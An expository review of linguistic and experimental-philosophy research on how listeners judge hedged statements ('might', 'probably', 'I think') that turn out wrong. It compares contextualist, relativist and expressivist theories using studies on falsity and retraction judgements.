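# How People Judge Hedged Statements That Turn Out Wrong

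## Hedged claims and the judgements listeners can make about them

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "might", "probably" or "I think", that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, meaning the responsibility the speaker takes for its being true. Hedging is common. The philosopher van Elswyk notes in *Hedged testimony* that researchers have counted a hedge every fifteen seconds in some settings. Many hedged claims turn out to be wrong, and linguists, philosophers and psychologists have studied whether listeners then call the statement false, expect the speaker to take it back, call the speaker a liar, or trust the speaker less next time. A listener can make one of these judgements without the others, and they are easy to confuse.

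One example recurs in this literature. The philosopher John MacFarlane (2008) used it in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, and Knobe and Yalcin (2014) turned it into a story for experimental participants in *Epistemic modals and context*. Sally and George are talking about whether Joe is in Boston. Sally reviews all the information she has, concludes that there is no way to know for sure, and says "Joe might be in Boston." George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. In a comparison version, Joe is still in Berkeley, but Sally makes a bare assertion (the same claim with no hedge) and says "Joe is in Boston." It is useful to add a third version, with Joe again in Berkeley, in which she says "I think Joe is in Boston."

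### The embedded claim and the whole statement

Each of Sally's hedged statements contains a claim that could stand alone, "Joe is in Boston". Linguists call this claim the prejacent; "embedded claim" is a plainer name. The embedded claim is false in every version of the story, but that doesn't settle whether the whole statement is false. The phrase "hedged false statement" is ambiguous because it could mean either a hedged statement that contains a false claim or one that is false as a whole. "Hedged wrong answer" is a safer term for any hedged statement whose embedded claim is false, because it leaves open whether the whole statement is false.

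The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example of someone who has forgotten their grandmother's travel plans and says that she might be in Venezuela, when she is in Brazil. The speaker seems to have said something true, even though "My grandmother is in Venezuela" would be false. Not everyone accepts that the hedged statement is true. On one view, "might" adds nothing to the content of a sentence and only shows that the speaker is unsure of it, so the only content here is the false claim that the grandmother is in Venezuela. Defenders of this view can reply that the remark seems correct because it is sincere, and that we mistake its sincerity for truth.

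In ordinary conversation, it can be unclear whether a denial is aimed at a hedged statement or at the claim inside it. MacFarlane imagines telling someone that, according to rumour, they are leaving California, and getting the answer "That's completely false!" The answer denies the departure, not the existence of the rumour. MacFarlane does not think George is likewise denying only that Joe is in Boston if he tells Sally "that's false". One reason is that it sounds natural for Sally to reply "scratch that, I was wrong", whereas a person who passes on a false rumour has nothing to take back, because there really was a rumour. MacFarlane (2010), in *Epistemic Modals*, adds a test with a different hedge. If Sally had said "It's unlikely that Joe is in Boston", George could hardly answer "That's wrong, I just saw him down the hall", although the embedded claim is just as false. So a listener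 cannot always use a denial to reject only the claim inside the hedge.

These are one philosopher's intuitions about invented dialogues, and other theorists have argued that people who deny a "might" claim are sometimes denying the embedded claim. If a test asks whether "that" is false, participants could take "that" to mean either claim. Asking whether "what Sally said" is false, as Knobe and Yalcin did, is better, but it may still be ambiguous to a listener who thinks Sally was tentatively offering Boston as her answer.

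### What the hedges mean

Taken literally, "might *p*" is true relative to a body of information if and only if *p* holds in at least one of the possibilities that the information does not rule out. Before the email, Sally's information leaves open that Joe is in Boston and that he is in Berkeley, so "Joe might be in Boston" is true relative to it. The email rules out every possibility in which he is in Boston, so the same sentence is false relative to the enlarged information. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whose information counts, which this definition does not specify.

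"Probably" makes a stronger claim, that *p* is more likely than not given the information. If what Sally knows makes it 70 per cent likely that Joe is in Boston, "Joe is probably in Boston" is true relative to what she knows, even if he turns out to be in Berkeley. "I think Joe is in Boston", read literally, is a report about Sally's belief. It is true if she believes that Joe is in Boston, wherever he is, and false if she does not.

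On these readings, Joe's being in Berkeley does not by itself show that Sally's statement was false when she made it. But "I think" has a second use, which may well be the more important one in conversation. Van Elswyk illustrates it by pairing the same answer with two different questions. Suppose George asks "Where do you think Joe is?" and Sally says "I think he's in Boston." She has correctly told him her opinion. Now suppose he asks "Where is Joe?" and she gives the same answer. George wants to know about Joe, and Sally's state of mind matters to him only as a sign of how far to rely on her. She is tentatively claiming that Joe is in Boston, and that claim is wrong as an answer to his question.

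Which of the two uses applies therefore depends largely on what the people in the conversation are trying to find out, which linguists call the question under discussion. Van Elswyk extends the point to "might", "probably" and "it is possible that", which can all present the embedded claim weakly. He argues that a bare assertion signals that the speaker knows the claim to be true, and that a hedge cancels this signal. This explains why "I know" and "I learned" do not hedge. They imply that the claim is true, so they cannot present the speaker as having less than knowledge.

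*Epistemicity and communicative strategies* reports an experiment on how certain a speaker seems to listeners when using different wordings. The 121 participants played trainee detectives investigating an art theft, and watched a colleague contradict someone else's statement in one of three ways. The colleague said "The suspect was in need of money", either on its own or after "I believe that" or "I know that". Participants then rated how certain they thought the colleague was, using a slider from 0 (not at all certain) to 100 (very certain). The average rating was 80.3 for "I know that", 72.9 for the statement on its own and 56.0 for "I believe that".

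In a companion experiment, 86 people chose among the same wordings and then rated the evidence they had relied on. The wordings ranked in the same order, with average evidence ratings of 86.2 for "know", 79.5 for the bare assertion and 66.5 for "believe". Speakers also adapted to their audience, choosing "believe" more often when briefing a colleague than when interrogating a suspect (425 times against 310) and "know" less often (123 against 205). Hearers made little or no allowance for this, since their ratings hardly differed between the two settings.

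Hearers inferred about 17 points less certainty from "I believe" than from a bare assertion, but their ratings stayed above the middle of the scale. That is roughly what one would expect if they heard "I believe" as weakening the claim about the suspect's finances. The seven-point gap between "know" and the bare assertion counts slightly against van Elswyk's idea that a bare assertion already signals knowledge, but it is too small to refute it. The experiment did not include "might" or "probably", and the hearers never learned whether the suspect had needed money, so it measured how sure a speaker sounds but not how people judge a speaker whose claim turns out to be wrong.

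### Different questions about the same remark

After George reads out the email, an experimenter can ask a listener several questions. The most direct is whether the claim was false. Knobe and Yalcin asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the sentence "What Sally said is false." Agreement with a sentence like that is called a falsity judgement.

Other questions concern retraction. Knobe and Yalcin asked other participants whether it would be *appropriate* for Sally to take back her statement, for example by saying "Ok, scratch that". A listener can consistently answer yes and still deny that she is *required* to take it back. People sometimes withdraw remarks out of politeness, or to tidy up a conversation, when nobody could have insisted on it.

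Both retraction questions are easy to confuse with whether Sally should have spoken as she did. MacFarlane separates being wrong *in* claiming something from being wrong *to* claim it. If all the evidence points to the butler, Sherlock Holmes is right to name the butler, and would be at fault for keeping quiet, even if the gardener did it. But Holmes should still withdraw the claim if it turns out to be false. MacFarlane thinks this confusion affects an example that his critics Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies used against him. Alex says the keys might be in the drawer. Billy looks, finds nothing, and crossly asks why Alex said so. Alex protests that the claim was only that they might be there. We side with Alex, but perhaps only because Billy's complaint is unfair, which has no bearing on whether the claim should now stand.

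Listeners can also judge Sally herself. A lie judgement usually depends on what she believed when she spoke. A judgement of reliability is about whether George should put less weight on what Sally tells him next time. According to a proposal that van Elswyk attributes to the linguist Elin McCready, a hedged statement does not count towards the speaker's record, so Sally would not gain or lose credit whether or not Joe was in Boston.

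A listener can consistently give a different answer to each question about a sincere and well-founded "might". The table shows one set of answers a reasonable listener could give about Sally, not experimental results.

| Question | A possible answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is what she said false? | No | Her information left Boston open |
| May she take it back? | Yes | Boston is no longer worth considering |
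| Must she take it back? | No | She can say that Boston was open when she spoke |
| Did she lie? | No | She believed what she said |
| Is she a less reliable source? | Perhaps slightly | She admitted to being unsure, but the city she named was wrong |

Another reasonable listener could make the opposite judgement in several of these cases, especially about whether Sally's claim was false and whether she must retract it. Theories of "might" also differ on these questions.

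### Three theories of "might"

Contextualism is the view that a "might" claim is true or false according to the information relevant when the speaker made it. In the simplest version, this is the speaker's own information. Sally's statement was then true, and the email doesn't change that, so she has no false statement to retract. MacFarlane objects that George's disagreement would then make no sense, since George isn't disputing any claim about what Sally knew. Contextualists can answer by counting the information of everyone in the conversation. In MacFarlane's original story, George had seen Joe in Berkeley an hour earlier, so the group's information already excluded Boston and Sally spoke falsely. But the wider the group, the harder it is to explain why Sally was entitled to make the claim, because she had no idea what other people knew. Von Fintel and Gillies propose a compromise, which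 MacFarlane labels "cloudy contextualism". On this view, a "might" claim has several readings at once, some about the speaker's information and some about the group's. Sally may withdraw her statement because a stronger reading turned out false, but she doesn't have to, because she can stand by a weaker reading that is still true.

The version with the email is a cleaner test. Knobe and Yalcin changed the story to make clear that Sally could not get the decisive evidence when she spoke, and George did not have it either. Contextualism now predicts that she spoke truly, whether the relevant information is Sally's alone or hers and George's together.

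Relativism is the view that the truth of a "might" claim depends on the information of whoever assesses it. Sally can correctly count her own words as true when she speaks. George, who has the email in front of him, can correctly count the same words as false, and so can Sally a moment later. So can anyone who reads the story, since the reader knows where Joe is. Relativism therefore predicts that experimental participants will call Sally's statement false. In *Relativism*, MacFarlane (2011) adds that a speaker must retract an earlier assertion if it is not true as assessed from the speaker's present position. By this rule, Sally was right to speak but must now retract. The rule matters to the theory because relativism and a speaker-based contextualism agree on everything at the moment of speaking and differ only over what happens afterwards. MacFarlane allows that people sometimes use "might"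 as shorthand for "as far as I know now", and that a speaker who meant this may stand by the claim. This concession is sensible, but it means that a few speakers who refuse to retract would not refute the theory, though a general pattern of refusal would be more damaging.

Expressivism is the view that a "might" claim expresses a state of mind and is itself neither true nor false. According to Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, a speaker who says "Joe might be in Boston" expresses that her state of mind is compatible with his being there, but does not describe that state of mind. *Semantic Expressivism for Epistemic Modals* (2021) similarly holds that "Jane might be late" expresses that the speaker does not accept that Jane won't be late. On this view, Sally's claim cannot be false, and listeners can judge only whether it is fit to accept. It was fit to accept before the email but not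 after it.

On this account, people could still call Sally's statement false, as Yalcin's own example suggests. Suppose that there is no lead on Pluto and that nobody has any evidence either way. Yalcin is strongly inclined to call "There might be lead on Pluto" false, and explains this as a judgement that one cannot accept the sentence together with the stipulated facts. A participant who ticks "false" for Sally's statement could be making the same kind of judgement. MacFarlane thinks the harder problem for expressivists is Sally's "I was wrong". She never believed that Joe was in Boston, her evidence justified keeping the possibility in mind, and it was reasonable of her to mention it, so it is not obvious what she could have been wrong about.

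## When listeners call a hedged claim false

Relativism predicts that listeners who know the embedded claim is false will call a "might" claim false, even when the speaker had no way of finding out. Knobe and Yalcin tested this prediction with a story about Fat Tony, a mobster who fakes his death by planting evidence of his murder at the docks. The next evening, he watches a panel of experts on television discuss whether he is dead. Expert A and Expert B have both studied the evidence. Expert A says, "Fat Tony is dead." Expert B, who is more cautious, says, "Fat Tony might be dead."

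Each of the 130 participants read one sentence that called either Expert A's or Expert B's remark true or false, and rated their agreement with the sentence from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). They all knew that Fat Tony was alive, so relativism implies that they should judge Expert B's remark as harshly as Expert A's. They judged it much less harshly, agreeing far more that it was true than that it was false. Knobe and Yalcin give the averages only in a graph, but *Might do better* (Beddor and Egan, 2018) puts them at about 5 for "true" and 2 for "false".

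Philosophers usually tell these stories with an eavesdropper who judges the speaker's claim. In a further experiment with 123 people, Fat Tony told his henchmen either that one expert's remark was true or that it was false, and participants rated how much they agreed with him. Although Fat Tony knew he was alive, agreement averaged about 5 when he called Expert B's remark true and about 3 when he called it false.

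The shift from 2 to 3 is small but hard for contextualists to explain. On their view, Expert B spoke truly and Fat Tony is mistaken when he calls the remark false. If so, participants should have rejected his verdict as firmly as they rejected the suggestion that Expert A was right, but they did not. The results are still worse for the relativist prediction, although Knobe and Yalcin say that they have undermined one argument for relativism, not refuted the theory.

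The story may have helped Expert B by presenting him alongside a colleague who was flatly wrong and describing him as the more cautious of the two, which would draw attention to his hedge. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants were also reluctant to call Sally's "might" claim false, and the story about Sally and Joe has no rival expert.

### Why the asker wants to know

These experiments gave participants no reason to care whether Expert B's remark was true. In ordinary life, people usually have a purpose when they ask whether a remark was true, and Beddor and Egan suspected that the verdict depends on that purpose.

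In their best-known story, John sees his family doctor about a sore throat, and her test indicates a 75 per cent chance that he does not have strep throat. She tells him "You probably don't have strep throat", but recommends a throat culture to be safe. Two days later the culture comes back positive, which indicates a 90 per cent chance that he does have it. John repeats the family doctor's statement to a different doctor, who has the result, and asks whether it is true. In one version, he asks because he is trying to work out whether he needs antibiotics. In the other, he wants to know whether he can rely on the family doctor, and the new doctor checks her work and finds no mistakes. Participants then chose which reply to John was correct, "No, it's not" or "Yes, it is."

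The family doctor's words, her evidence and the culture result are the same in both versions. Yet 74 per cent of participants chose "No, it's not" when John was deciding about antibiotics, and only 39 per cent when he was asking about the doctor. Phillips and Mandelkern (2020), in *Eavesdropping*, repeated the experiment and added versions in which the family doctor says "I don't think you have strep throat." They analysed answers from 473 people and found a wider gap. For "probably", 83 per cent answered "No, it's not" when John needed to know whether he was ill, and 29 per cent when he was asking about the doctor's competence. For "I don't think", the figures were 75 and 27 per cent, and the choice of hedge made no significant difference.

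The table lists these results alongside those of the other experiments in the series. In the Fat Tony stories, a detective is either hunting a murderer and needs to know whether Fat Tony is alive, or checking whether the original forensic work was competent. Accuphine is a fictional drug that a doctor says might cure John, but a researcher already knows that it does not work.

| Story and hedge | "Not true" when the asker needs the fact | "Not true" when the asker is checking the speaker | Experimenters |
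|---|---|---|---|
| Accuphine, "might" | 85% | 67% | Beddor and Egan |
| Fat Tony, "might" | 59% | 33% | Beddor and Egan |
| Fat Tony, "probably" | 69% | 53% | Beddor and Egan |
| Strep, "probably" | 74% | 39% | Beddor and Egan |
| Strep, "probably", with reworded answers | 73% | 17% | Beddor and Egan |
| Strep, "probably" | 83% | 29% | Phillips and Mandelkern |
| Strep, "I don't think" | 75% | 27% | Phillips and Mandelkern |

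The effect goes in the same direction every time, but its size in the strep story should be treated with some caution. In the version about the family doctor's reliability, participants also read that her work had passed inspection, but the version about antibiotics has no similar reassurance. Some participants may have sided with her for that reason. The stories about Fat Tony and accuphine don't have this imbalance, and their gaps are smaller (16 to 26 percentage points, compared with 35 to 56 in the strep story).

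Oddly, most people who read the accuphine story answered "false" even when John only wanted to know whether his doctor was any good. Beddor and Egan suspect that the stakes explain this, since participants had read that the drug would probably do John serious harm, which may have kept their attention on the drug.

They also checked whether people can tell what an asker wants. A separate group of 117 people read the "might" version of the Fat Tony story and chose the question the detective cared about most. When he was hunting a murderer, 89 per cent chose whether Fat Tony was alive, compared with 20 per cent when he was checking the forensic work. People agreed much more about the detective's purpose than about whether the expert's remark was true, so some of those who gave the unexpected verdict must have understood his purpose.

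### Three explanations

Beddor and Egan explain the effect with a theory they call flexible relativism. They keep the relativist idea that a "might" claim is true or false only relative to somebody's information. On their version, "Fat Tony might be dead" expresses the property of lacking information that rules out his death. The forensic expert has this property, but the informant who knows that Fat Tony is alive does not. A listener judging whether the remark is true can check it against either of them, and tends to choose the one whose information helps answer the question at issue.

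In the strep story, the probability that John is well is 75 per cent on the family doctor's evidence and 10 per cent on the new doctor's, so the remark is true relative to the family doctor's evidence and false relative to the new doctor's. John needs the 10 per cent figure to decide about antibiotics. He also needs to know whether 75 per cent was a fair reading of the family doctor's test if he wants to judge her competence.

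The theory also accounts for a case from the philosopher Janice Dowell. Someone buys a lottery ticket and explains, "I might win." When the ticket loses, a friend demands to know why the buyer bought it, since it didn't win. It would be strange for the buyer to reply, "You're right, what I said yesterday was false." The friend is asking whether the purchase was sensible, which depends only on what the buyer knew at the time.

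Beddor and Egan suppose that when nobody has raised a question, listeners charitably pick the information that makes the speaker right. This would explain why Expert B did well, and why opinion was more divided once Fat Tony had commented on the remark, since participants could no longer be charitable to both him and the original speaker. The explanation is ingenious, but charity and the question at issue can together accommodate almost any result until someone specifies how much weight each has, which Beddor and Egan leave for later work.

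Simple contextualism cannot explain the effect. On this view, the family doctor's remark was about the evidence she had and was true, and John's reasons for asking about it two days later cannot change that. A contextualist could reply that his reasons affect which evidence the new doctor takes her to have been talking about. If John is deciding about antibiotics, the new doctor would take her to have meant that he was probably well given the test and the culture together. Beddor and Egan object that she cannot have meant this, and that the new doctor can tell, because she was recommending the culture and did not know what it would show.

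Cloudy contextualism does better. If her remark put several claims in play at once, the new doctor can respond to whichever one bears on John's question. Beddor and Egan concede that a version of the theory with this rule would fit their data as well as their own theory does. But one of those claims would have to take the result of the culture into account, so the objection about what she could have meant seems to return.

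Perhaps no theory of truth is needed. John wants to know whether he has strep, so the new doctor who says "No, it's not" could simply be rejecting the embedded claim that he doesn't. An experiment by the philosopher Justin Khoo, which Beddor and Egan summarise, makes this more plausible. Khoo asked people to imagine that they were working on the Fat Tony investigation and knew that he was alive. Their agreement that "Fat Tony might be dead" was false averaged only 2.4 out of 7. They agreed more, with an average of 5, that it would be appropriate to reject the remark by saying something like "No, Fat Tony is alive". People are evidently willing to answer "No" to a hedged statement that they do not consider false.

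Beddor and Egan anticipated this explanation and designed the strep story to test it. The new doctor knows only that there is a 90 per cent chance John has strep, so she cannot reject the embedded claim outright. Participants still chose "No". Beddor and Egan then replaced the answers with "No, what she said isn't true" and "Yes, what she said is true", so that nobody could take "it" to stand for the embedded claim. Among 229 people, the gap grew to 73 per cent against 17.

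Neither result is decisive. Phillips and Mandelkern point out that participants had to answer "Yes" or "No", and at 90 per cent they may have picked whichever answer was more likely to be right about John's throat. The rewording helps less than it seems, because "what she said" is as ambiguous here as "what Sally said" was in the Boston story.

### The same pattern with "I think"

The versions with "I don't think you have strep throat" challenge all three explanations. Read literally, the sentence reports the family doctor's opinion, and the new doctor has no reason to doubt that she held it, even after seeing the culture result. Yet when John needed to know whether he was ill, three quarters of participants said that her remark was not true.

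A relativist could extend the theory to cover this, but the extension is hard to believe. It would make the truth of "I don't think you have strep" depend on the information of whoever assesses it, so a laboratory result could make it false on Wednesday that the doctor held that opinion on Monday. Expressivists would have to say that her remark was neither true nor false, although she either held the opinion or did not. Contextualists can vary whose evidence counts, but that does not help here, because the truth of a literal report of her opinion depends only on what she thinks.

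Phillips and Mandelkern conclude that "I think" needs a different explanation. Because the answers for "probably" are so similar, they argue, the same explanation likely covers both, in which case we cannot use such verdicts to decide which theory of "might" is correct. They accept that two unrelated causes could have produced similar numbers, but think this unlikely. Their argument doesn't refute relativism, but it removes much of the reason for adopting it, since relativists have relied heavily on what eavesdroppers and other outsiders would say.

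The results of this test fit the idea that "No" rejects the embedded claim much better than they fit its rivals. The idea applies easily to "I think", because listeners can reject "You don't have strep" whichever hedge the doctor uses. Beddor and Egan had doubted that people would use "not true" in this way. In their example, Alex has said that she heard Sarah will come to the party, Charlie asks whether what Alex said is true, and Billy answers "No, it's not." They could not clearly hear Billy's answer as a denial that Sarah will come. They may be right about "I heard", which passes on someone else's word, but the strep results suggest that they are wrong about "I think".

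### Two speakers who seem to conflict

Researchers can also test what people take a hedged statement to claim by asking them whether it is compatible with someone else's statement. Khoo and Phillips, in *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals*, gave 240 people a story in which two police inspectors separately investigate and report on a rumour that Fat Tony has died at the docks. Inspector A finds evidence at the docks that suggests, but does not prove, that Fat Tony died there, and reports that he "could have died at the docks". Inspector B watches security footage that proves Fat Tony did not die there, and reports that he "couldn't have died at the docks". Participants rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that at least one of the two claims must be false.

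For a relativist, at least one of the two inspectors' reports must be false, because whatever information we use to assess them either rules out Fat Tony's death at the docks or does not. For a contextualist, that depends on whether the inspectors were talking about the same evidence. In a second version of the story, the Chief of Police says on television that Fat Tony could have died at the docks. Inspector A, watching at home, calls the Chief's remark true, and Inspector B, in another house, calls it false. Here both theories predict a conflict, because even a contextualist thinks that the Chief made a single claim with a single truth value.

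Participants did not see a clear conflict between the "could" claims in either version. Agreement that one claim must be false averaged 4.38, close to the middle of the scale, compared with 5.96 for bare assertions. Whether the inspectors gave conflicting reports or conflicting verdicts on the Chief made no significant difference. A control condition suggests that participants understood the task. Agreement averaged 2.64 when one inspector said he had served twenty years on the force and the other said he himself had not, and 5.67 when they disagreed about the Chief's length of service.

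A relativist might reply that "false" is ambiguous between "false given what we know" and "false given what the speaker knew". Flexible relativism comes close to this, since Beddor and Egan suggest that "true" may contain an unspoken reference to someone's information. Khoo and Phillips answer that a speaker can normally use both meanings of an ambiguous word in the same sentence. We can say that a bound volume of blank pages is a book in one sense but not in another. But it sounds incoherent to say that a "might" claim is false, but also true because the speaker lacked the evidence. On Khoo and Phillips's own theory, people in different situations can apply "true" to the same remark differently, because the remark may be about the best evidence available, which changes from one situation to another. But the Chief's opinion is the same in each situation, so this would not explain similar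 answers about "I think".

Phillips and Mandelkern repeated the experiment with 405 people and added inspectors who say "I think Fat Tony died at the docks" and "I don't think Fat Tony died at the docks." Agreement that one of the claims must be false averaged 5.69 for bare assertions, 5.16 for "I think" and 4.62 for "could". They report that people treat "I think" and "could" similarly, and the difference between the two was not quite significant (p = 0.054). This somewhat overstates the similarity, because the average for "I think" is halfway between the averages for "could" and bare assertions.

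Two people can hold different opinions, so the inspectors' "I think" reports are, read literally, as compatible as two remarks about their own years of service. Yet agreement averaged 3.42 for the years-of-service remarks, the control condition in this experiment, and nearly two points higher for the opinions. Participants also gave similar ratings whether the inspectors stated their own opinions or passed verdicts on the Chief's, whereas for length of service this distinction made a difference of more than two points. Many participants must have treated "I think Fat Tony died at the docks" as a claim about Fat Tony.

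In *Epistemic Modal Disagreement*, Katz (2015) asked 265 people whether two speakers' claims could both be true. Each person read one of four stories. In one, two people at different distances watch a man approach. The person further away thinks he might be Fred, but the closer one sees a moustache that Fred doesn't have and thinks he can't be. Of those who read this story, 62 per cent said both could be right. Only 37 per cent said so when Sally and George discussed Joe face to face, compared with about 50 per cent when an FBI agent listened to Sally through a hidden microphone. When a bystander at a bus stop silently disagreed with a woman who feared she might have missed her bus, 74 per cent said both could be right. Relativism predicts a conflict in all four stories. A contextualism that counts the information of everyone in the conversation does better, and fails only in the FBI story.

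A larger follow-up by Katz gave less clear results. It combined four relations between the speakers, from ordinary conversation to remote eavesdropping, with four settings. The relation between the speakers hardly affected the answers, although contextualists consider it very important. Between 46 and 52 per cent of people saw a conflict for each relation. The setting mattered more, as 39 per cent saw a conflict in a coffee shop conversation and 60 per cent in a dispute in academic journals, perhaps because people expect academics to disagree. When the case involved an eavesdropper at a bus stop, about a quarter of participants saw a conflict in the earlier study, compared with 55 per cent in the later one.

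Khoo and Phillips, who credit this research to Katz and Salerno, think it fits well with their own. It also shows how hard the question is, since 24 per cent of those tested said that two people who flatly contradicted each other about the price of a plane ticket could both be right. Katz had to exclude these participants. Small differences between hedges on a question like this deserve little weight.

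### What listeners may be judging

Phillips and Mandelkern sketch two explanations that would cover "might", "probably" and "I think" together. One builds on Khoo's idea that people can object to a speaker's proposal that everyone accept a claim, whether or not the speaker's statement is false. Suppose someone says "The bank is open" on thin evidence, and a friend replies "No, the bank *might* be open." The friend is resisting the proposal to take it for granted that the bank is open, without claiming that it is closed. A speaker who hedges makes a weaker proposal, that everyone treat the embedded claim as a live possibility. A patient deciding about antibiotics may consider that proposal bad guidance, while someone reviewing the doctor's work can see that her evidence justified it.

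The strep story does not fit this account easily. There is still a 10 per cent chance that John is well, so the new doctor would be wrong to rule that out. Participants who answered "No" must have taken the family doctor to be proposing something stronger, perhaps that John should proceed as if he were well. Phillips and Mandelkern allow that "probably" and "I think" propose more than "might" does. That would also help explain why, in their version of the Boston story, people were more willing to call "I think Joe is in Boston" false than "Joe might be in Boston".

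The alternative, which they take from the linguist Manfred Krifka and others, is that speakers use a hedge to put the embedded claim forward cautiously, and the hedge is not part of what they claim. Listeners can then judge either the embedded claim or the whole hedged statement, depending on which bears on the question at issue. This is close to van Elswyk's account of the two uses of "I think", and it fits the inspectors' conflicting opinions better than any theory on which "I think" only describes the speaker. Its main difficulty is that participants rejected the embedded claim on evidence that fell short of proof. Phillips and Mandelkern propose testing this by having the family doctor say flatly, "You don't have strep." If people call that false just as often on the same 90 per cent evidence, they do not need certainty to reject a claim, and the difficulty is resolved.

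Reports of other people's opinions would be another useful test. Suppose someone says "John's mother thinks he doesn't have strep", and he does have it. Hardly anyone would call that remark false merely because she was mistaken. But if John's mother were a doctor whose judgement everyone in the conversation trusted, a speaker who reported her opinion would be telling them that he might well be healthy. The account based on proposals predicts that people would then be much more willing to answer "No".

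## When listeners think a hedged claim should be taken back

Two experiments on retraction by Knobe and Yalcin suggest that it is a mistake, though a natural one, to assume that a speaker should withdraw a claim if it is false and may stand by it if it is true. Relativists use this assumption to infer that Sally must take back "Joe might be in Boston" once she hears about the email, and simple contextualists use it to infer that she need not.

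The first continues the Fat Tony story. After the television discussion, new evidence convinces everyone that Fat Tony is alive. Both experts say, "I was wrong — Fat Tony was actually alive", although Expert A had said that he was dead and Expert B only that he might be. Eighty-two people rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that one of the experts was right to say "I was wrong". Agreement averaged between 6 and 7 for Expert A and about 4, the middle of the scale, for Expert B.

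Participants approved only mildly of Expert B's apology, but more than we would expect from the truth ratings, since most people had been unwilling to call Expert B's original remark false. It is hard to know what participants were approving of. An expert who suspected that Fat Tony was dead could say "I was wrong" about the suspicion, without meaning that the cautious remark had been false. Some participants may also have given Expert B credit for adding, correctly, that Fat Tony was alive.

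Knobe and Yalcin's other experiment avoids this problem by using a phrase that admits less, "Ok, scratch that". They gave 159 people the story about Sally and Joe, with either the "might" claim or the bare assertion. Some participants rated whether what Sally said was false, and others rated whether it would be appropriate for her to take it back. The two ratings were almost the same for the bare assertion but far apart for "might". Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, puts the average ratings for "might" at about 3 for falsity and 5.5 for retraction, compared with about 6 for both when Sally simply said that Joe was in Boston.

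Adding "might" therefore halved agreement that Sally's claim was false but hardly affected agreement that she could appropriately take it back. Knobe and Yalcin conclude that something other than falsity makes retraction appropriate. Because each participant answered only one of the questions, we can't tell how many individuals would have judged the same remark not false but still appropriate to take back. But a gap of 2.5 points between randomly assigned groups is too large to be due to chance.

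### The same gap with "I think"

Phillips and Mandelkern repeated the experiment with 242 people and added a version in which Sally says "I think Joe is in Boston." For "might", the average rating for retraction was 1.69 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary) higher than the average for falsity. For "I think", it was 0.88 higher, still a large difference. For the bare assertion, there was again no significant difference.

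The gap is smaller for "I think" mostly because people were more willing to call that version false, by about half a standard deviation. They considered retraction about equally appropriate after either hedge.

If Sally says "I think Joe is in Boston" and someone replies "No, he's in Berkeley," she can naturally answer "Oh, scratch that." She would have nothing to take back if "I think" only reported her opinion, so she is presumably withdrawing the suggestion that Joe is in Boston. The same could be true when she says "might", in which case the results are evidence about tentative suggestions in general and show little about the meaning of "might".

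### Appropriate or required?

Kneer (2022) points out in *Contextualism Versus Relativism* that anything a speaker is required to do is at least appropriate, but not everything appropriate is required. It is appropriate to speak clearly, or to thank someone for a correction, but people who do neither have not usually broken a rule of conversation. MacFarlane's rule says that speakers are *required* to retract a claim that is not true as they now assess it. Knobe and Yalcin's finding about what is appropriate could therefore be correct without supporting his rule.

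Kneer gave 159 people the "might" version of the Boston story and changed only the statement they rated. Agreement that it would be appropriate for Sally to take back what she said averaged 5.75, close to the original finding. Agreement that she was *required* to take it back averaged 3.41, slightly but significantly below the middle of the scale. The difference between the two wordings was 1.19 standard deviations. Kneer had earlier found an average of 3.2 for "required" with the same story, and a similar story set in China had produced an average of only 1.6.

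An example by the philosopher Diana Raffman shows why people might give both answers. Sally says Joe might be in China, and George tells her he can't be, because he doesn't have his visa yet. Sally replies, "Oh, I didn't realize that. Then certainly he can't be in China." She has accepted the correction and changed her mind without taking anything back. Nobody would think she still owed George a retraction, though offering one would have been fine.

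Marques independently ran two experiments on the same question. In the first, 203 people in the United States read about Sally and rated either whether what she said was false or whether she was required to take it back. For "might", the average ratings were 3.49 for falsity and 3.26 for required retraction, which did not differ significantly. In the second, 334 Spanish speakers, mainly students and academics in Barcelona, read a translated version in which Sara says that José is, or might be, in Barcelona, and he turns out to be in Valencia. Each participant again answered one question, this time about whether what Sara said was false, whether it was appropriate for her to take it back, or whether she was required to.

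The table shows the average ratings from the Boston story and its Spanish translation, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Dashes mark questions the experimenters did not ask.

| Experiment | What the speaker said | False | Retraction appropriate | Retraction required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Yalcin | Bare assertion | About 6 | Just over 6 | – |
| Knobe and Yalcin | "Might" | About 3 | About 5.5 | – |
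| Kneer | "Might" | – | 5.75 | 3.41 |
| Marques, US | "Might" | 3.49 | – | 3.26 |
| Marques, Spain | Bare assertion | 6.19 | 5.89 | 5.42 |
| Marques, Spain | "Might" | 2.17 | 4.43 | 2.91 |

The Spanish experiment is the most informative because it includes all three questions and both kinds of claim. Hedging lowered agreement that the claim was false by 4 points, agreement that the speaker was required to retract by 2.5, and agreement that retraction was appropriate by only 1.5. Spanish speakers also favored withdrawing a "might" claim much less than Americans did. Their average of 4.43 is barely above the middle of the scale, so it would be an exaggeration to say they thought Sara ought to take it back in any sense.

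### False bare assertions

Marques unexpectedly found that when Sally said without hedging that Joe was in Boston, American participants agreed that this was false but agreed significantly less that she was required to take it back. Marques does not try to explain this difference, but it looks less like an accident because the Spanish results show a smaller difference in the same direction (6.19 for falsity and 5.42 for required retraction).

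An earlier experiment by Kneer on claims about taste fits the pattern. In one version, a man had called fish sticks delicious as a child although he had never liked them. Participants clearly considered the claim false (an average of 5.96), but their agreement that he was required to take it back averaged only 4.25. "Required" seems a strong word for an everyday remark, and people hesitate to apply it even when the remark was plainly false.

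This makes the low ratings for "might" harder to interpret. Kneer's experiment on the Boston story had no bare assertion for comparison, so the average of 3.41 could partly reflect a general reluctance to say that anyone is required to retract anything. In the Spanish results, the same question got 5.42 for the bare assertion and 2.91 for "might", so that reluctance is not the whole explanation, and people do see much less of a duty to retract the hedged claim. Anyone who uses "required" as a measure should still compare the ratings with those for a false bare assertion, not just check whether they are above or below 4.

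The reluctance also matters for MacFarlane's theory as a whole. His rule applies to every assertion, and he bases it on the philosopher Michael Dummett's view that a speaker must withdraw an assertion that proves incorrect. If ordinary speakers only partly accept that requirement for plain statements of fact, it is a weak foundation for a theory of "might".

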